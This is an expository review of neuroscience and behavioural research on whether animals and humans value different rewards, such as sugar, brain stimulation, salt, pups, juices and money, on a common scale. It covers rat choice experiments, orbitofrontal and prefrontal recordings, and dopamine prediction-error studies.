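Conover and Shizgal (1994), in *Competition and summation between rewarding effects of sucrose and lateral hypothalamic-stimulation*, gave rats a choice between sugar water and electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. Stimulation there is so rewarding that rats may miss their only meal of the day for it. Each rat had two dry spouts in front of it. Touching one sent sugar water through a tube into its mouth, and touching the other triggered a short train of electrical pulses. The sugar water drained out through an opening in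 the rat's stomach, so the rat tasted and swallowed it without filling up.

Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, report results for one rat that had gone 17 hours without food. The rat worked for trains of 34 and 38 pulses of electrical brain stimulation when nothing else was on offer, but chose sugar over those trains when it could have either. It was indifferent between sugar and trains of about 43 pulses, and it chose the stimulation almost every time once the trains were strong enough. If it had taken sugar only when the stimulation was not worth working for, it would have kept choosing the 34-pulse trains.

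The experimenters then combined the two rewards. One spout now gave sugar together with 43 pulses, and the other gave pulses alone. Earlier, 48 pulses had been enough to make the rat give up the sugar, but it took 68 to make it give up the combination. Shizgal reports in a longer chapter, also called *On the neural computation of utility*, that five of the six rats in the whole group preferred the combination to the same stimulation without sugar.

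The rat traded the taste of sugar for a number of pulses, and it took more pulses to make the rat switch when the sugar came with pulses of its own. Simple priorities cannot explain this result. A rat that always put sugar first would never have given up the combination, and one that always put stimulation first would have left it for anything noticeably stronger than 43 pulses. A fixed rule such as "take the current above 48 pulses" fits the first experiment but fails in the second.

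The test does not show that the two values add exactly. If the combination was worth twice as much as the sugar, then raising the pulses from 48 to 68, an increase of about 40 per cent, doubled the value of the current, which would have to grow roughly with the square of the number of pulses. That is plausible, because Randy Gallistel and his students found that the value of stimulation climbs steeply at first and then levels off, but checking it would require the curve for this rat.

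### Where the need for salt comes in

In *Effects of sodium depletion on competition and summation between rewarding effects*, Conover, Woodside and Shizgal (1994) repeated the choice test with a salt solution instead of sugar. They gave rats a diuretic to deplete their sodium. The depleted rats gave up trains of stimulation for the salt solution, but rats with normal sodium levels did not. The rewarding effects of salt and stimulation also added together, as those of sugar and stimulation had. Sodium depletion did not change how hard the rats worked for stimulation alone.

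A full stomach lowered the value of sugar. While the drain in the stomach stayed open, a rat's preference for sugar plus stimulation over stimulation alone held steady for half an hour. With the drain closed, the rat drank about 30 ml of sugar water, a very large meal, and by the end its preference had vanished. Two other rats came to prefer stimulation alone, so the taste of sugar now reduced the value of the combination. Stimulation alone kept its value, or lost much less than the sugar did.

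Shizgal and Conover conclude that bodily need adjusts the value of each taste before the brain combines it with the value of the stimulation. At the early stage, the brain must still distinguish salty from sweet, or a lack of salt could not make salt specifically more attractive. At the later stage, where the electrode acts, only the amount of value remains. If a lack of salt acted on that amount, it would also change the value of the stimulation. The experimenters had not yet checked whether a lack of salt leaves the value of sugar unchanged, and listed this as a future test.

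Their account also explains why a crude electric current can be rewarding to a rat. The electrode makes many neurons fire in step, which no natural event does. In an auditory nerve, such a volley produces noise. But the reward depends only on the total number of impulses in a given time, so a hundred neurons firing ten times each have the same effect as twenty firing fifty times each. Because the signal carries only an amount, the electrode can easily imitate it. In Shizgal's view, the rat can tell that the lever delivers something valuable but not what it is.

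This may be why brain stimulation can replace such different rewards. In 1991 Leonard Green and Howard Rachlin measured how readily rats replaced one reward with another when the work required for each changed. Food and water were poor substitutes for each other, as one would expect when the food is dry. Stimulation was a good substitute for both, about as good as it was for stimulation from a second lever.

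Food and water could share a scale even though no amount of water would make up for having no food at all. *Viewing animals as economic agents* argues from this that real goods are often not exchangeable. If a rat's drive were the sum of its squared shortfalls of food and water, no amount of drinking would remove the part that comes from hunger, yet the rat would still trade a little water for a little food while it was short of both.

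A measured exchange rate also depends on what the rat can get after the test. If it gets extra food at home, it works less for food in the test chamber as each portion requires more work. If it has to earn all its food in the chamber, it works harder and keeps its intake almost constant over a wide range of work requirements. Rats usually get no brain stimulation at home, yet they readily take less of it when it requires more work. Shizgal takes this as a sign that a decision also uses information about the kind of reward and where else the animal can find it. A single value for each reward would therefore not be enough to predict what a rat does over a whole day.

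### Food against cold, and pleasure as the currency

The physiologist Michel Cabanac (1991), in *Pleasure*, describes rats that left a warm shelter for a treat. The rats ate for two hours a day and always had ordinary chow in the shelter. Once a week, very tasty food lay at the end of a 16-metre zigzag maze, in moving air at −15°C. The rats ran to it, ate a short meal, ran home to warm up and went out again. They got up to half of the day's nutrients this way, although frostbite sometimes damaged their ears and tail tips. For less tasty food, they went only once or twice and stayed for less time.

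Hunger cannot explain the journeys, since the rats could eat chow in the warm. They put up with some cold for the taste itself, and with more cold for a better taste. A further experiment suggests that they were not seeking energy either. Swiergiel and Cabanac (1988), in *Influence de la richesse énergétique de l'aliment sur le comportement alimentaire*, put the whole daily meal of seven rats at the cold end of the maze. For ten days at a time, the food had its normal energy content, 30 per cent less or 30 per cent more. Animals with unlimited food tend to eat more of a poor diet to make up the energy. These rats ate the same weight of all three foods and got thinner on the poor one, mostly because they ate little of it in the first three to five days. Swiergiel and Cabanac think that the rats responded to how good the food tasted, which probably rose with its energy content. Keramati and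 Gutkin's theory also bases the reward for eating on an estimate from taste and smell.

Cabanac argues from such conflicts, and similar ones in people, that felt pleasure is the common currency for choosing between motives. He counts displeasure as negative pleasure and holds that people and animals do whatever makes the sum largest. Salon's *The point of pleasure* (2004) quotes him as applying this to "any, and I mean any, decision in our lives".

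Cabanac's best evidence comes from people, who can rate their pleasure separately from choosing. Twelve volunteers played a video game for an hour and rated how pleasant it was every five minutes. In another session, they rated their comfort while the room cooled from 25°C to 7°C. Finally, they played in the cooling room and could leave whenever they liked. He predicted that each would leave when the pleasure of the game and the displeasure of the cold added up to zero. The predicted and actual times correlated at about 0.98, and people typically stayed three to five minutes longer than predicted. He attributes the delay to the time it takes to decide, though the game may also have distracted them from the cold.

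In a related experiment, volunteers in swimsuits walked on a treadmill. When Cabanac and a colleague set the room temperature, the walkers chose steeper slopes in colder rooms. When they set the slope instead, the walkers chose cooler rooms for steeper climbs. In both cases, the walkers chose the combinations for which the sum of their own earlier ratings was most favourable. The choices also made physiological sense, because the walkers produced more heat when they lost more to the air. They did not need to know their body temperature to do this.

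The ratings predict choices well in these cases, but they cannot show that pleasure causes every choice. Shizgal cites a 1991 study in which people addicted to heroin worked vigorously for low doses of morphine but not for salt water, although they rated the morphine as worth nothing and the salt water about the same. Shizgal therefore proposes that a signal for continuing or stopping an action controls behaviour, and that people feel it as pleasure or pain only when it reaches their attention.

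Cabanac's thesis that pleasure guides choice is harder to test in rats. He measures an animal's pleasure by what it chooses, so he cannot also use pleasure as independent evidence for why it chose. The experiment with frostbitten rats shows a graded trade-off between taste and cold, but the result would be the same if the rats felt nothing.

### Pups as rewards

Theories that define reward by the parent's own bodily needs do not easily explain why mothers work for access to young. Mother rats will press a lever repeatedly if each press delivers a pup, according to the review *What can challenging reproductive contexts tell us about the rat's maternal behavior?* *Wired for motherhood* describes an experiment by Hauser and Gandelman in which nursing mice pressed for pups at a much higher rate than virgin females did, even though the reward was the same, so the difference lay in the females.

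Researchers mostly compare pups with other rewards by testing place preference. They give a mother one reward in one chamber and a different reward in another, then empty both chambers and time how long she spends in each. In the first week after giving birth, mothers come to prefer a chamber where they have been with pups, but not one where they have had food.

Mattson and colleagues (2001), in *Comparison of two positive reinforcing stimuli*, used this method to compare pups with cocaine. Eight days after giving birth, mothers preferred the chamber they associated with pups, but by day sixteen they preferred the one they associated with cocaine. This fits the evolutionary prediction that how much a mother gives up for her young should depend on circumstances. Newborn rats cannot keep warm or feed themselves, and an hour of care helps them less as they grow. The result does not prove that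 mothers come to value pups less, because their hormones are also changing and may alter how much they value cocaine.

Whether mothers prefer pups to cocaine also depends on the dose. In *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*, Pereira and Morrell (2020) trained mothers for four days. Each day, a mother spent an hour in one chamber with her eight pups, after two hours apart from them, and half an hour in another chamber after a cocaine injection. On the eighth day after birth, she could move freely between the empty chambers for an hour. They chose a dose of 1 mg/kg because a good number of mothers then preferred each side. A dose of 5 mg/kg produces the strongest preference for a cocaine chamber in mothers tested without the pup alternative. Measuring a full exchange rate would require testing several doses and several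 numbers of pups, and in a place preference test the mother gives up only time in an empty chamber.

In more natural surroundings, a mother often does not have to choose. Rats become sexually receptive again within a day of giving birth. When researchers gave these females both pups and a male in a large enclosure, the females cared for the young and mated, but in different places and at different times. An experiment that forces an immediate choice therefore measures a priority that the animal might not otherwise need to set.

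### Wanting a taste that had always been disgusting

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge studied what happens when an animal has a need for the first time. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an online essay, describes their procedure. The rats had never lacked salt. A small metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a tube sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats found this disgusting and soon avoided the lever, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall.

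The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that produce the bodily state of severe salt deprivation. The rats had never tasted salt while they needed it, but the next time the lever came out, without any salt water, they went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it.

A learner that stored only a value for the lever could not have done this. That value was negative, and only tasting salt in the new state could have raised it. The rats must have stored something more specific, such as an expectation of a salty taste, and re-evaluated it according to their current need. This agrees with Shizgal and Conover's conclusion that need has its effect while the brain still distinguishes one taste from another.

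Lever pressing, however, often lags behind a change in need. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They later tested the rats when they were thirsty instead of hungry, and neither device delivered anything. Rats that had previously had the pellets and sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever, but the others pressed it no more than they pulled the chain.

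The essay suggests that the delay before the reward explains the difference. Salt water followed the cue immediately, whereas the hungry rats had to press a lever, walk to a food tray and lift a flap. One of Balleine's results supports this. Rats that had learned to press while hungry still pressed often when they were full, but then did not enter the tray. Their pressing reflected the food's old value, while their behavior at the flap reflected its current one. The smell of food near the tray might have caused this, but when a later experiment deliberately varied the distance from the reward, experience again mattered more for the earlier action.

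Dickinson noticed the same thing in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and still wanted watermelon, so he set out to buy more. He felt ill only when he saw the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

An exchange rate can therefore depend on which action in a sequence the experimenter measures. Balleine's full rats would have seemed to value food highly if he had counted only lever presses, and hardly at all if he had counted only visits to the tray.

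### Choices that do not fit one scale

Past hunger can affect starlings' later choices. Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004) taught starlings about two equally good sources of food, one while the birds were hungry and the other after they had eaten. The birds later preferred the source they had learned about when hungry, whether or not they were hungry when choosing. They behaved as if they had stored how much the food once helped them. The salt-starved rats did the opposite, so neither result shows how animals value things in general.

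Adding a poor third option can also change how a starling chooses between two better ones. This should not happen if each option has a fixed value. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) found that this seemingly irrational change was a response to hunger. Birds that trained with the extra option had eaten a different amount, and the effect disappeared when the researchers evened out the birds' energy state.

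Hunger is a less obvious explanation for the choices of the grey jays that Waite studied in 2001. He put raisins inside tubes, which the birds are wary of entering. The jays preferred one raisin 28 cm inside to two at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm. If they ranked the options on a single scale, they should also have preferred one raisin at 28 cm to three at 56 cm, but they did not. A rule such as "take the nearer food unless the other tube holds at least two more raisins" produces this pattern without combining distance and amount into one value.

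McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) showed that natural selection can favour intransitive choices. An option that an animal turns down may still be there later, so the value of each choice depends on what else is on offer. Such choices are still compatible with a single scale of selection, since an animal choosing in this way leaves the most descendants. But they make a single scale harder to test for, because almost any pattern of choice is consistent if an option's value may depend on everything around it. Supporting this explanation therefore requires evidence that rejected options remain available or are renewed in the animal's environment.

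*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) draws a more radical conclusion from human inconsistency, that people have no universal scale of value, only separate scales that apply in particular contexts. In its example, a university is choosing between a candidate with a citation score of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, and another with scores of 40 and 7. Walasek and Brown hold that there is no common scale for weighing the first candidate's 22-point lead in citations against the second's 3-point lead in teaching. The university can decide by research alone, by teaching alone, or by counting how many scales each candidate wins on, but it cannot trade citations against teaching.

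They apply the same reasoning to hunger and thirst. Someone who picks a sorbet when thirsty and fries when hungry may be using a different scale each time. They point out that how much people will pay to avoid pain depends heavily on how much money they have on hand, which would be odd if pain and money had fixed places on one scale. If people do rank options separately on several scales and then combine the rankings, reversals of preference would be normal, because a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that no such method can satisfy a short list of reasonable demands for consistency.

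Part of this argument applies only to a scale with fixed exchange rates. Walasek and Brown say that a common currency requires a fixed trade-off between attributes, but a drive that combines several needs is one number with shifting exchange rates. Similarly, a pound matters more to someone who has few of them. Preferences that change while the chooser's needs and means stay the same are harder to explain with a single scale. Walasek and Brown acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that something does not exist, and their evidence concerns people choosing among things such as jobs, flats and cameras.

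Rats trade sugar for pulses of stimulation, and enough of one makes up for the loss of the other. Walasek and Brown think this is impossible if the two goods are valued on separate scales. Defenders of separate scales could reply that sugar and stimulation both count as "something good to have now" and so already share a scale. That reply is less convincing for a frostbitten rat that accepts more cold for better food. Green and Rachlin's results with rats leave the question open for food and water, the pair with which the problem began. Two goods could be poor substitutes because they lie on one steeply curved scale or because they lie on two separate scales. An experimenter could distinguish these by keeping a rat moderately hungry and thirsty and changing the amounts of food and water in small steps. If there is one scale, a little more water should always make up for a little less food,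 whereas a rat that followed one need at a time would ignore the extra water until thirst became the stronger need.

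## Recordings from the cortex: whether different goods share one value scale

A rat that trades a little food for a little water may be following a single scale of value, but we cannot tell from its choices whether that scale exists in its brain. Neuroscientists have looked for such a scale by recording brain activity while monkeys and people evaluate goods or choose between them. A common value signal would track how much a good is worth to the animal now, whatever the good is. It should be equally strong for two goods the animal is indifferent between, and it should weaken for a good the animal has had enough of.

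Most of the search has focused on two neighbouring regions at the front of the brain. The orbitofrontal cortex lies behind the eye sockets, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies beside it, nearer the midline. Some researchers use the two names for the same area.

### Monkeys choosing between juices

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from single orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys that chose between two juices offered in varying amounts. They worked out the relative value of the juices from the amounts between which a monkey was indifferent. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three of apple, for example, every offer can be expressed in drops of apple juice by counting each drop of grape as three.

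Experiments of this kind have identified three groups of neurons, according to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*. Offer value cells track the value of one of the juices on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it. Chosen value cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey takes, and chosen juice cells signal only which juice it takes. The table shows what each kind of cell would track at this exchange rate, with values in drops of apple juice.

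| Offer | Monkey takes | Offer value cell for apple | Chosen value cell | Chosen juice cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | Grape | 2 | 3 | Grape |
| 1 grape or 4 apple | Apple | 4 | 4 | Apple |
| 2 grape or 4 apple | Grape | 4 | 6 | Grape |

The chosen value cells are the best candidates for a common signal. An offer value cell for apple juice might be tracking only volume, because within a session the juice's value rises with its volume. A chosen value cell has to respond equally to one drop of grape juice and three of apple, which are equal only in their value to the monkey.

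The activity of the orbitofrontal neurons did not depend on which side each juice was on. In several other brain areas, value changes the activity of neurons that also respond to a place or a movement. But Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, point out that most orbitofrontal neurons show no relation to value, and that some fire less as value rises.

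Juices are also rather similar goods. Grape and apple juice both supply water and sugar, so a scale that covers both might apply only to drinks. *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, a page on Wolfram Schultz's website, describes a harder test in which monkeys chose between bundles, each containing two rewards in different amounts. When a monkey chose two bundles equally often, single neurons responded to them similarly, although the amounts of juice differed. They responded more strongly to a preferred bundle even when it contained less of one component. A neuron that tracked the volume of only one juice would not respond this way.

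A later experiment used bundles of two juices to measure how satiety changes a juice's value to a monkey. As the monkey drank its fill of one juice, a bundle containing that juice became less attractive. The experimenters then added more of the other juice until the monkey was again indifferent between that bundle and an unchanged one. The amount they added measures how much value the first juice had lost. In the orbitofrontal cortex, signals for the value of the chosen bundle closely followed this change within recordings of the same neuron. These signals therefore come close to what a common scale requires, though only for drinks.

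### Firing rates that change with the menu

In an experiment by Léon Tremblay and Schultz in 1999, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. Later experiments have mostly found that responses depend on the alternatives, though Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found less dependence in 2008.

One explanation is that neurons adjust their sensitivity to the range of values on offer. Suppose a neuron can fire between 0 and 20 times a second. If the apple juice on offer is worth between 0 and 10 units, each unit adds 2 impulses a second. If the grape juice is worth between 0 and 5 units, a similar neuron for grape can add 4 impulses a second for each unit. An offer of apple juice worth 5 units then produces 10 impulses a second in the apple neuron, while an offer of grape juice worth the same amount produces 20 in the grape neuron.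 A circuit that chose the juice with the higher firing rate would pick grape, even though the two offers are equally good.

*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of offers does not shift monkeys' preferences, and concludes that the decision circuit corrects for the neurons' adjustment to the range. If so, the common scale depends on both the firing rates and how later neurons weight their inputs, and an experimenter cannot infer an offer's value from one neuron's rate without knowing the range.

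Hayden and Niv prefer the simpler explanation that these neurons encode a relative preference. A relative preference is the result of a comparison, so it cannot also be an input to it. They cite experiments that present two options one after the other. Activity during the first option correlates with its value, but also with the chance that the animal will choose it. Activity during the second option correlates with the difference in value between the two. Preferences stay stable when the range changes, which shows that the brain avoids the error in the juice example, but this stability is compatible with either explanation.

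### Food, money and electric shocks in the scanner

Researchers can compare a wider range of goods in people. They mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Vikram Chib and colleagues compared money, snacks and trinkets. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* reports that one region of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much participants were willing to pay, whatever the kind of good. Their choices in the scanner agreed with these valuations.

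Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher compared food with money. The exchange rate between the two is a stricter test, because people differ in how much money they would give up for a snack, and activity on a common scale should differ accordingly. Walasek and Brown doubt that people have a universal scale of value, but they describe evidence that the rear part of this region tracks exchange rates between food and money, and between money and the sight of attractive faces.

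*The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* describes an analysis that pooled many experiments. Several brain regions responded to the value of rewards in general, but when the researchers analysed each type of reward separately, only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded to the value of every type.

Such overlap does not prove that the brain uses the same code for different goods. The scanner averages over tens of thousands of neurons at each point. If half of them tracked the value of food and the other half the value of money, activity there would rise for a better snack and for a larger sum, but no single neuron would represent both on one scale. *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products* reports that the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, responded to the value of both pleasurable and useful products.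 It gives the usual interpretation, that the result is consistent with a common currency, but the result is equally consistent with two mixed populations of neurons.

Researchers can do better by examining the pattern of activity across many points. They train a computer program to predict the value of one kind of good from these patterns, then test it on another kind. If a program trained on food can predict the value of money, the two patterns must have something in common. Two earlier experiments had succeeded with patterns in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, according to *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (Zhang, Fanning and colleagues, 2017). But both used only rewards, and a large reward is both more valuable and more salient (important or attention-grabbing) than a small one, so the shared pattern could have reflected salience rather than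 value.

A severe shock is highly salient but has a very low value, so experiments with punishments can separate salience from value. Zhang and colleagues showed 18 people shapes that predicted money, a monetary loss, a pleasant face or an electric shock to the ankle. Each outcome had four levels, such as $1, $5, $20 and $100 for gains, and followed its shape on a third of trials. Participants rated each shape's pleasantness from 1 to 9. The researchers used this rating as the shape's value and the squared distance from the neutral point of 5 as its salience. Shapes rated 1 and 9 had opposite values but the same salience, 16, while a neutral shape had a salience of 0.

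Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with value and showed no significant effect of salience. Activity in the ventral striatum reflected both value and salience. Some other regions, including the anterior insula, were most active for very good and very bad prospects and least active for neutral ones. Without the punishments, these regions could have been mistaken for value regions, because their activity was also higher for very good prospects than for neutral ones.

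Zhang and colleagues regard their results as strong support for a neural common currency. Their control for salience is an advance, but with 18 participants, the lack of a significant effect in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex does not rule out a role for salience there. Participants also rated the prospects instead of trading them. This kept choice signals out of the measurement, but the researchers could not check the activity against an exchange rate. Activity patterns in both the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum still carried information about the kind of outcome (money, a face or a shock).

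### A common scale without a common currency

Edmund Rolls has long argued that the brain needs this information about kind. In *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, Rolls (2021) holds that different rewards share a common scale, meaning that their values fall in a similar range so that each reward wins some of the time. He also holds that the brain does not convert them into a common currency, which in his usage would keep only the amount. A circuit that received only "worth 7" would have no basis for making the animal chew instead of swallow, or go to the river instead of into the sun.

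His evidence is that different neurons in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex respond to different stimuli. Some respond to sweet or salty tastes, some to water, and others to temperature or texture. Neurons that respond to fat in the mouth also respond to paraffin and silicone oil, which feel similar but have no food value.

In one experiment, a monkey drank glucose solution until it refused more. An orbitofrontal neuron gradually stopped responding to glucose but still responded to blackcurrant juice. Rolls had discovered this effect, called sensory-specific satiety, while recording from the hypothalamus of another monkey. A neuron there had stopped responding to a sweet taste after the monkey had eaten its fill, but it responded strongly when he offered the monkey a peanut. Later, when the monkey had eaten enough banana, the neuron stopped responding to banana but still responded to peanuts,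 which the monkey still ate.

This agrees with Shizgal and Conover's conclusion, drawn from rats, that need takes effect while the brain still distinguishes one taste from another. Rolls places this effect in the orbitofrontal cortex, because neurons in the primary taste cortex of macaques keep responding to a food after the animal has had enough of it. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* complicates this division by reporting that, in monkeys choosing between juices, neurons in the taste cortex represented the juice's subjective value as well as its flavour and quantity. However, these responses seem to relate to consuming the juice, so the taste cortex may not be where the brain works out the value of an offer.

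The dispute over whether to call this a common currency is partly about words. If signals for taste and warmth are on the same scale and their sizes determine the choice, many neuroscientists would say that the animal has a common currency, even though each signal also identifies its reward. Spurrett's definition could cover this too. The recordings suggest that the brain has both reward-specific and general value signals. Offer value cells respond to the value of one particular juice, while chosen value cells respond to the value of whichever juice the animal chose. An animal can use the first kind to choose and the second to learn how well its choice turned out.

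### What happens when researchers disturb these regions

Recordings show that neural activity correlates with value, but not that choices depend on that activity. Electrical stimulation provides some evidence that they do. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) found that stimulating a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex disrupted its comparison of offers. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* also argues for a causal link. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* found groups of cells similar to those in monkeys, and silencing the lateral part of the orbitofrontal cortex made the mice's exchange rates between juices erratic.

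By contrast, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that rats chose normally after researchers inactivated the medial part of the orbitofrontal cortex. The mouse experiment silenced a different part, so the two results don't directly conflict. But Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, write that animals don't need the region for simple choices between options whose values they have experienced directly. They propose that it represents the structure of a task (what leads to what), and that value is one of many things an animal can predict from this.

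Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, describe lesion experiments in which rats needed the ventral striatum whenever they compared values, even one apple with three apples. They needed the orbitofrontal cortex only when the flavour or identity of the reward mattered, as in a choice between apples and oranges. This suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex has more to do with what a reward is than with how much of it there is, and that it matters most for comparing different kinds of goods.

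Timing also suggests that the cortex is not the only source of value signals. In monkeys and rats choosing between offers, value-related activity appeared in the ventral striatum before it did in the frontal cortex. Stott and Redish list many more regions whose activity varies with reward, including the visual cortex, where a valuable target may just attract more attention. If several of these regions compute value separately, they may rank food and water differently, and the brain would need some way to settle the conflict, though nobody yet knows whether the signals have to agree.

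### A brain that computes no economic value

Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain usually makes choices without any common scale of value, which goes further than doubting where the scale is. They define value narrowly, as a number for the worth of a single item that can be compared with the number for any other item and does not depend on the alternatives. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers when it has to, but see little evidence that it normally does.

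Many choices don't seem to require putting a value on each option. Someone who is very thirsty can choose an orange over a car, and someone who has to travel can choose the car, without assigning a value to either. People also use shortcuts such as the "priority heuristic", in which they compare options on the most important attribute and move to the next only if the difference is too small. Bee swarms choose nest sites well even though each scout checks only three or four of about twenty relevant features, and checks them poorly. The scouts' signals correlate with a site's quality, although no bee has calculated its overall value. Hayden and Niv think a neuron's activity could also correlate with value without the brain calculating value.

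A correlation between neural responses and value may even arise by chance. Suppose neurons merely distinguish three rewards, and each neuron has its own arbitrary order of response to them. Of the six possible orders, one rises with value and one falls with it, so about a third of these neurons would seem to encode value. With four rewards, the share drops to a twelfth. This objection therefore matters most for experiments with few options. Arbitrary ordering is also a weaker explanation for why neurons respond similarly to different bundles that a monkey likes equally. Attention, arousal and vigour remain possible explanations, because they also increase with value and might be similar for equally attractive bundles.

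Hayden and Niv propose testing whether a neuron encodes value by showing two pictures together for the first time, each of which signals 0.1 ml of juice. If the neuron encodes value, it should respond as it does to a single picture that signals 0.2 ml. A neuron that only identified familiar pictures would not be expected to respond this way. As of 2021, they knew of no experiment that had done this. The test would establish a scale for juice, but a common scale requires the same result when one of the pictures signals an equally attractive amount of something else. For food and water, a failure would be hard to interpret because a meal may change the value of a drink, as it does in several versions of the drive equation.

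They also propose that much learning does not rely on the value of options. In an actor-critic algorithm, an adaptive critic computes prediction errors, and a separate actor uses them to strengthen or weaken its tendency to take each action. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up always taking the third. Its final weights could then be 0, 0, 1 and 0, which don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

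An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues supports this idea. People learned which of two options was rewarded more often, and which of two others was punished less often. They then chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to take the punishing option, which had been the right choice in its pair, even though the rewarding option was worth more. A learner that stored each option's value on one scale should not do this. But neurons that adjust their sensitivity to the range of outcomes could produce the same error if the brain did not fully correct for that adjustment.

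### The defence, and what remains in dispute

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, answers by distinguishing the times and places at which a common currency can operate. An actor might not compare values when it chooses, but it still needs a number for the reward while it is learning. If its reward can come from food or safety, that number has to put the two on one scale. Sripada concludes that even the supposedly value-free algorithms rely on a common currency.

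On this point the two sides disagree mostly about definitions. Hayden and Niv grant that reinforcement learning presupposes a common reward, and their argument about the actor concerns what it stores for later choices. They define value as the worth of a single item, which is closer to reward than to the long-term value of an action. The actor-critic algorithm does away only with the value of actions and still needs the reward. Sripada also argues that a learned policy conveys information about value, because it identifies the actions that bring in the most reward. This argument is less persuasive, because Sripada requires a currency to represent how much better one option is than another, and a policy that gives four actions weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 does not represent that.

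Sripada concedes that a person using the priority heuristic does not choose directly by overall value, but argues that people choose the heuristic by weighing its likely accuracy against the time and effort it takes. Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman found that people plan more carefully when the stakes are higher, but only where careful planning improves the result. If people simply tried harder for larger rewards, they would plan more carefully in both cases. The finding supports the idea that people weigh costs and benefits when choosing how to think. It does not show that food and water share a value scale, because a brain could weigh accuracy against effort and still handle each need separately.

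The two sides also differ over inconsistent choices. Suppose people are evenly split between a job candidate with a good personality and one with a strong work ethic. Adding a third candidate who closely resembles the first takes votes mainly from the first. Fixed values don't predict this, but Sripada describes a model that does, in which attention moves between personality and work ethic and each candidate's advantages add up on one scale until one candidate has enough to be chosen. The two similar candidates gain at the same moments, so they split the choices that the first would have won alone. Inconsistent choices therefore rule out a fixed value for each candidate without ruling out a common scale in the brain.

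Hayden and Niv anticipate this kind of reply and warn that it becomes circular if an option's value may change with every recent event and every alternative. Sripada answers that models such as the shifting-attention one make specific predictions and can fail. That is a reasonable defence of each model, but experimenters still have to test whether the quantity it adds up exists in the brain. Sripada cites imaging evidence that the same regions respond to many goods and that their activity predicts exchange rates, but does not address Hayden and Niv's objections about relative codes and the identity of rewards. The proposed test with two pictures would address those objections more directly.

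Sripada's claim that all reinforcement learning uses a common currency also depends on there being a single learner. A brain with separate learning loops for food and water could use reinforcement learning without putting the two on one scale. Recordings of value in the cortex cannot show whether the brain merges the two before it learns, because it could use a shared scale when choosing in either case. The evidence has to come from the signals that drive learning, above all those of dopamine neurons.

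## Dopamine and need-sensing neurons: what the learning signal carries

The brain could use different signals for choice and learning, because choice compares options before the animal acts, while learning corrects expectations after the outcome arrives. Suppose a mouse expects food worth 5 at the end of a path but finds water worth 5 instead. If it learns from a single prediction error, the error is 5 − 5 = 0 and the path keeps its value of 5, which will mislead the mouse when it is hungry but not thirsty. If it has separate errors for food and water, they are −5 and +5, and it corrects both expectations.

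The main candidate for the learning signal is dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release across much of the brain. Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions*, give several reasons for this. These neurons fire in bursts when an outcome is better than expected and fall quiet when it is worse. Activating them artificially is enough to make animals learn. Their axons reach every brain structure implicated in economic choice, including the striatum, a large region beneath the cortex that helps select actions. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* describes the brief response to rewards and their predictors as the fastest and strongest change in dopamine.

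In the simplest version of this theory, all dopamine neurons broadcast the same number, so food and water must already share a unit.

### Food and juice in one unit

Lak and colleagues tested whether dopamine responses reflect how much of one reward a monkey would trade for another. They taught two monkeys that each of six pictures predicted a different reward. The juice was blackcurrant, a second juice or equally likely to be either, and the amount was either always 0.45 ml or equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6 ml. When the monkeys chose between pairs of pictures, their usual preferences were transitive in all 20 possible sets of three. The researchers then found the amount of blackcurrant juice that each monkey valued as much as each picture, which let them express the value of all six pictures in millilitres of that juice.

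During the recordings, the monkeys saw one picture at a time and had no choice to make, so the responses could not reflect a comparison between options. About two thirds of the 77 neurons responded more strongly the more blackcurrant juice a picture was worth. Pictures of equal worth produced indistinguishable responses even when they predicted different rewards. One monkey was indifferent to small risks in the amount of juice, and its neurons responded differently to different juices but not to risk. The other monkey preferred risky amounts, and its neurons' responses varied with both juice type and risk. When the first monkey was offered a larger gamble, between 0.1 and 1.2 ml, it preferred the gamble to a guaranteed amount equal to its average, and the five neurons tested responded more strongly to the gamble.

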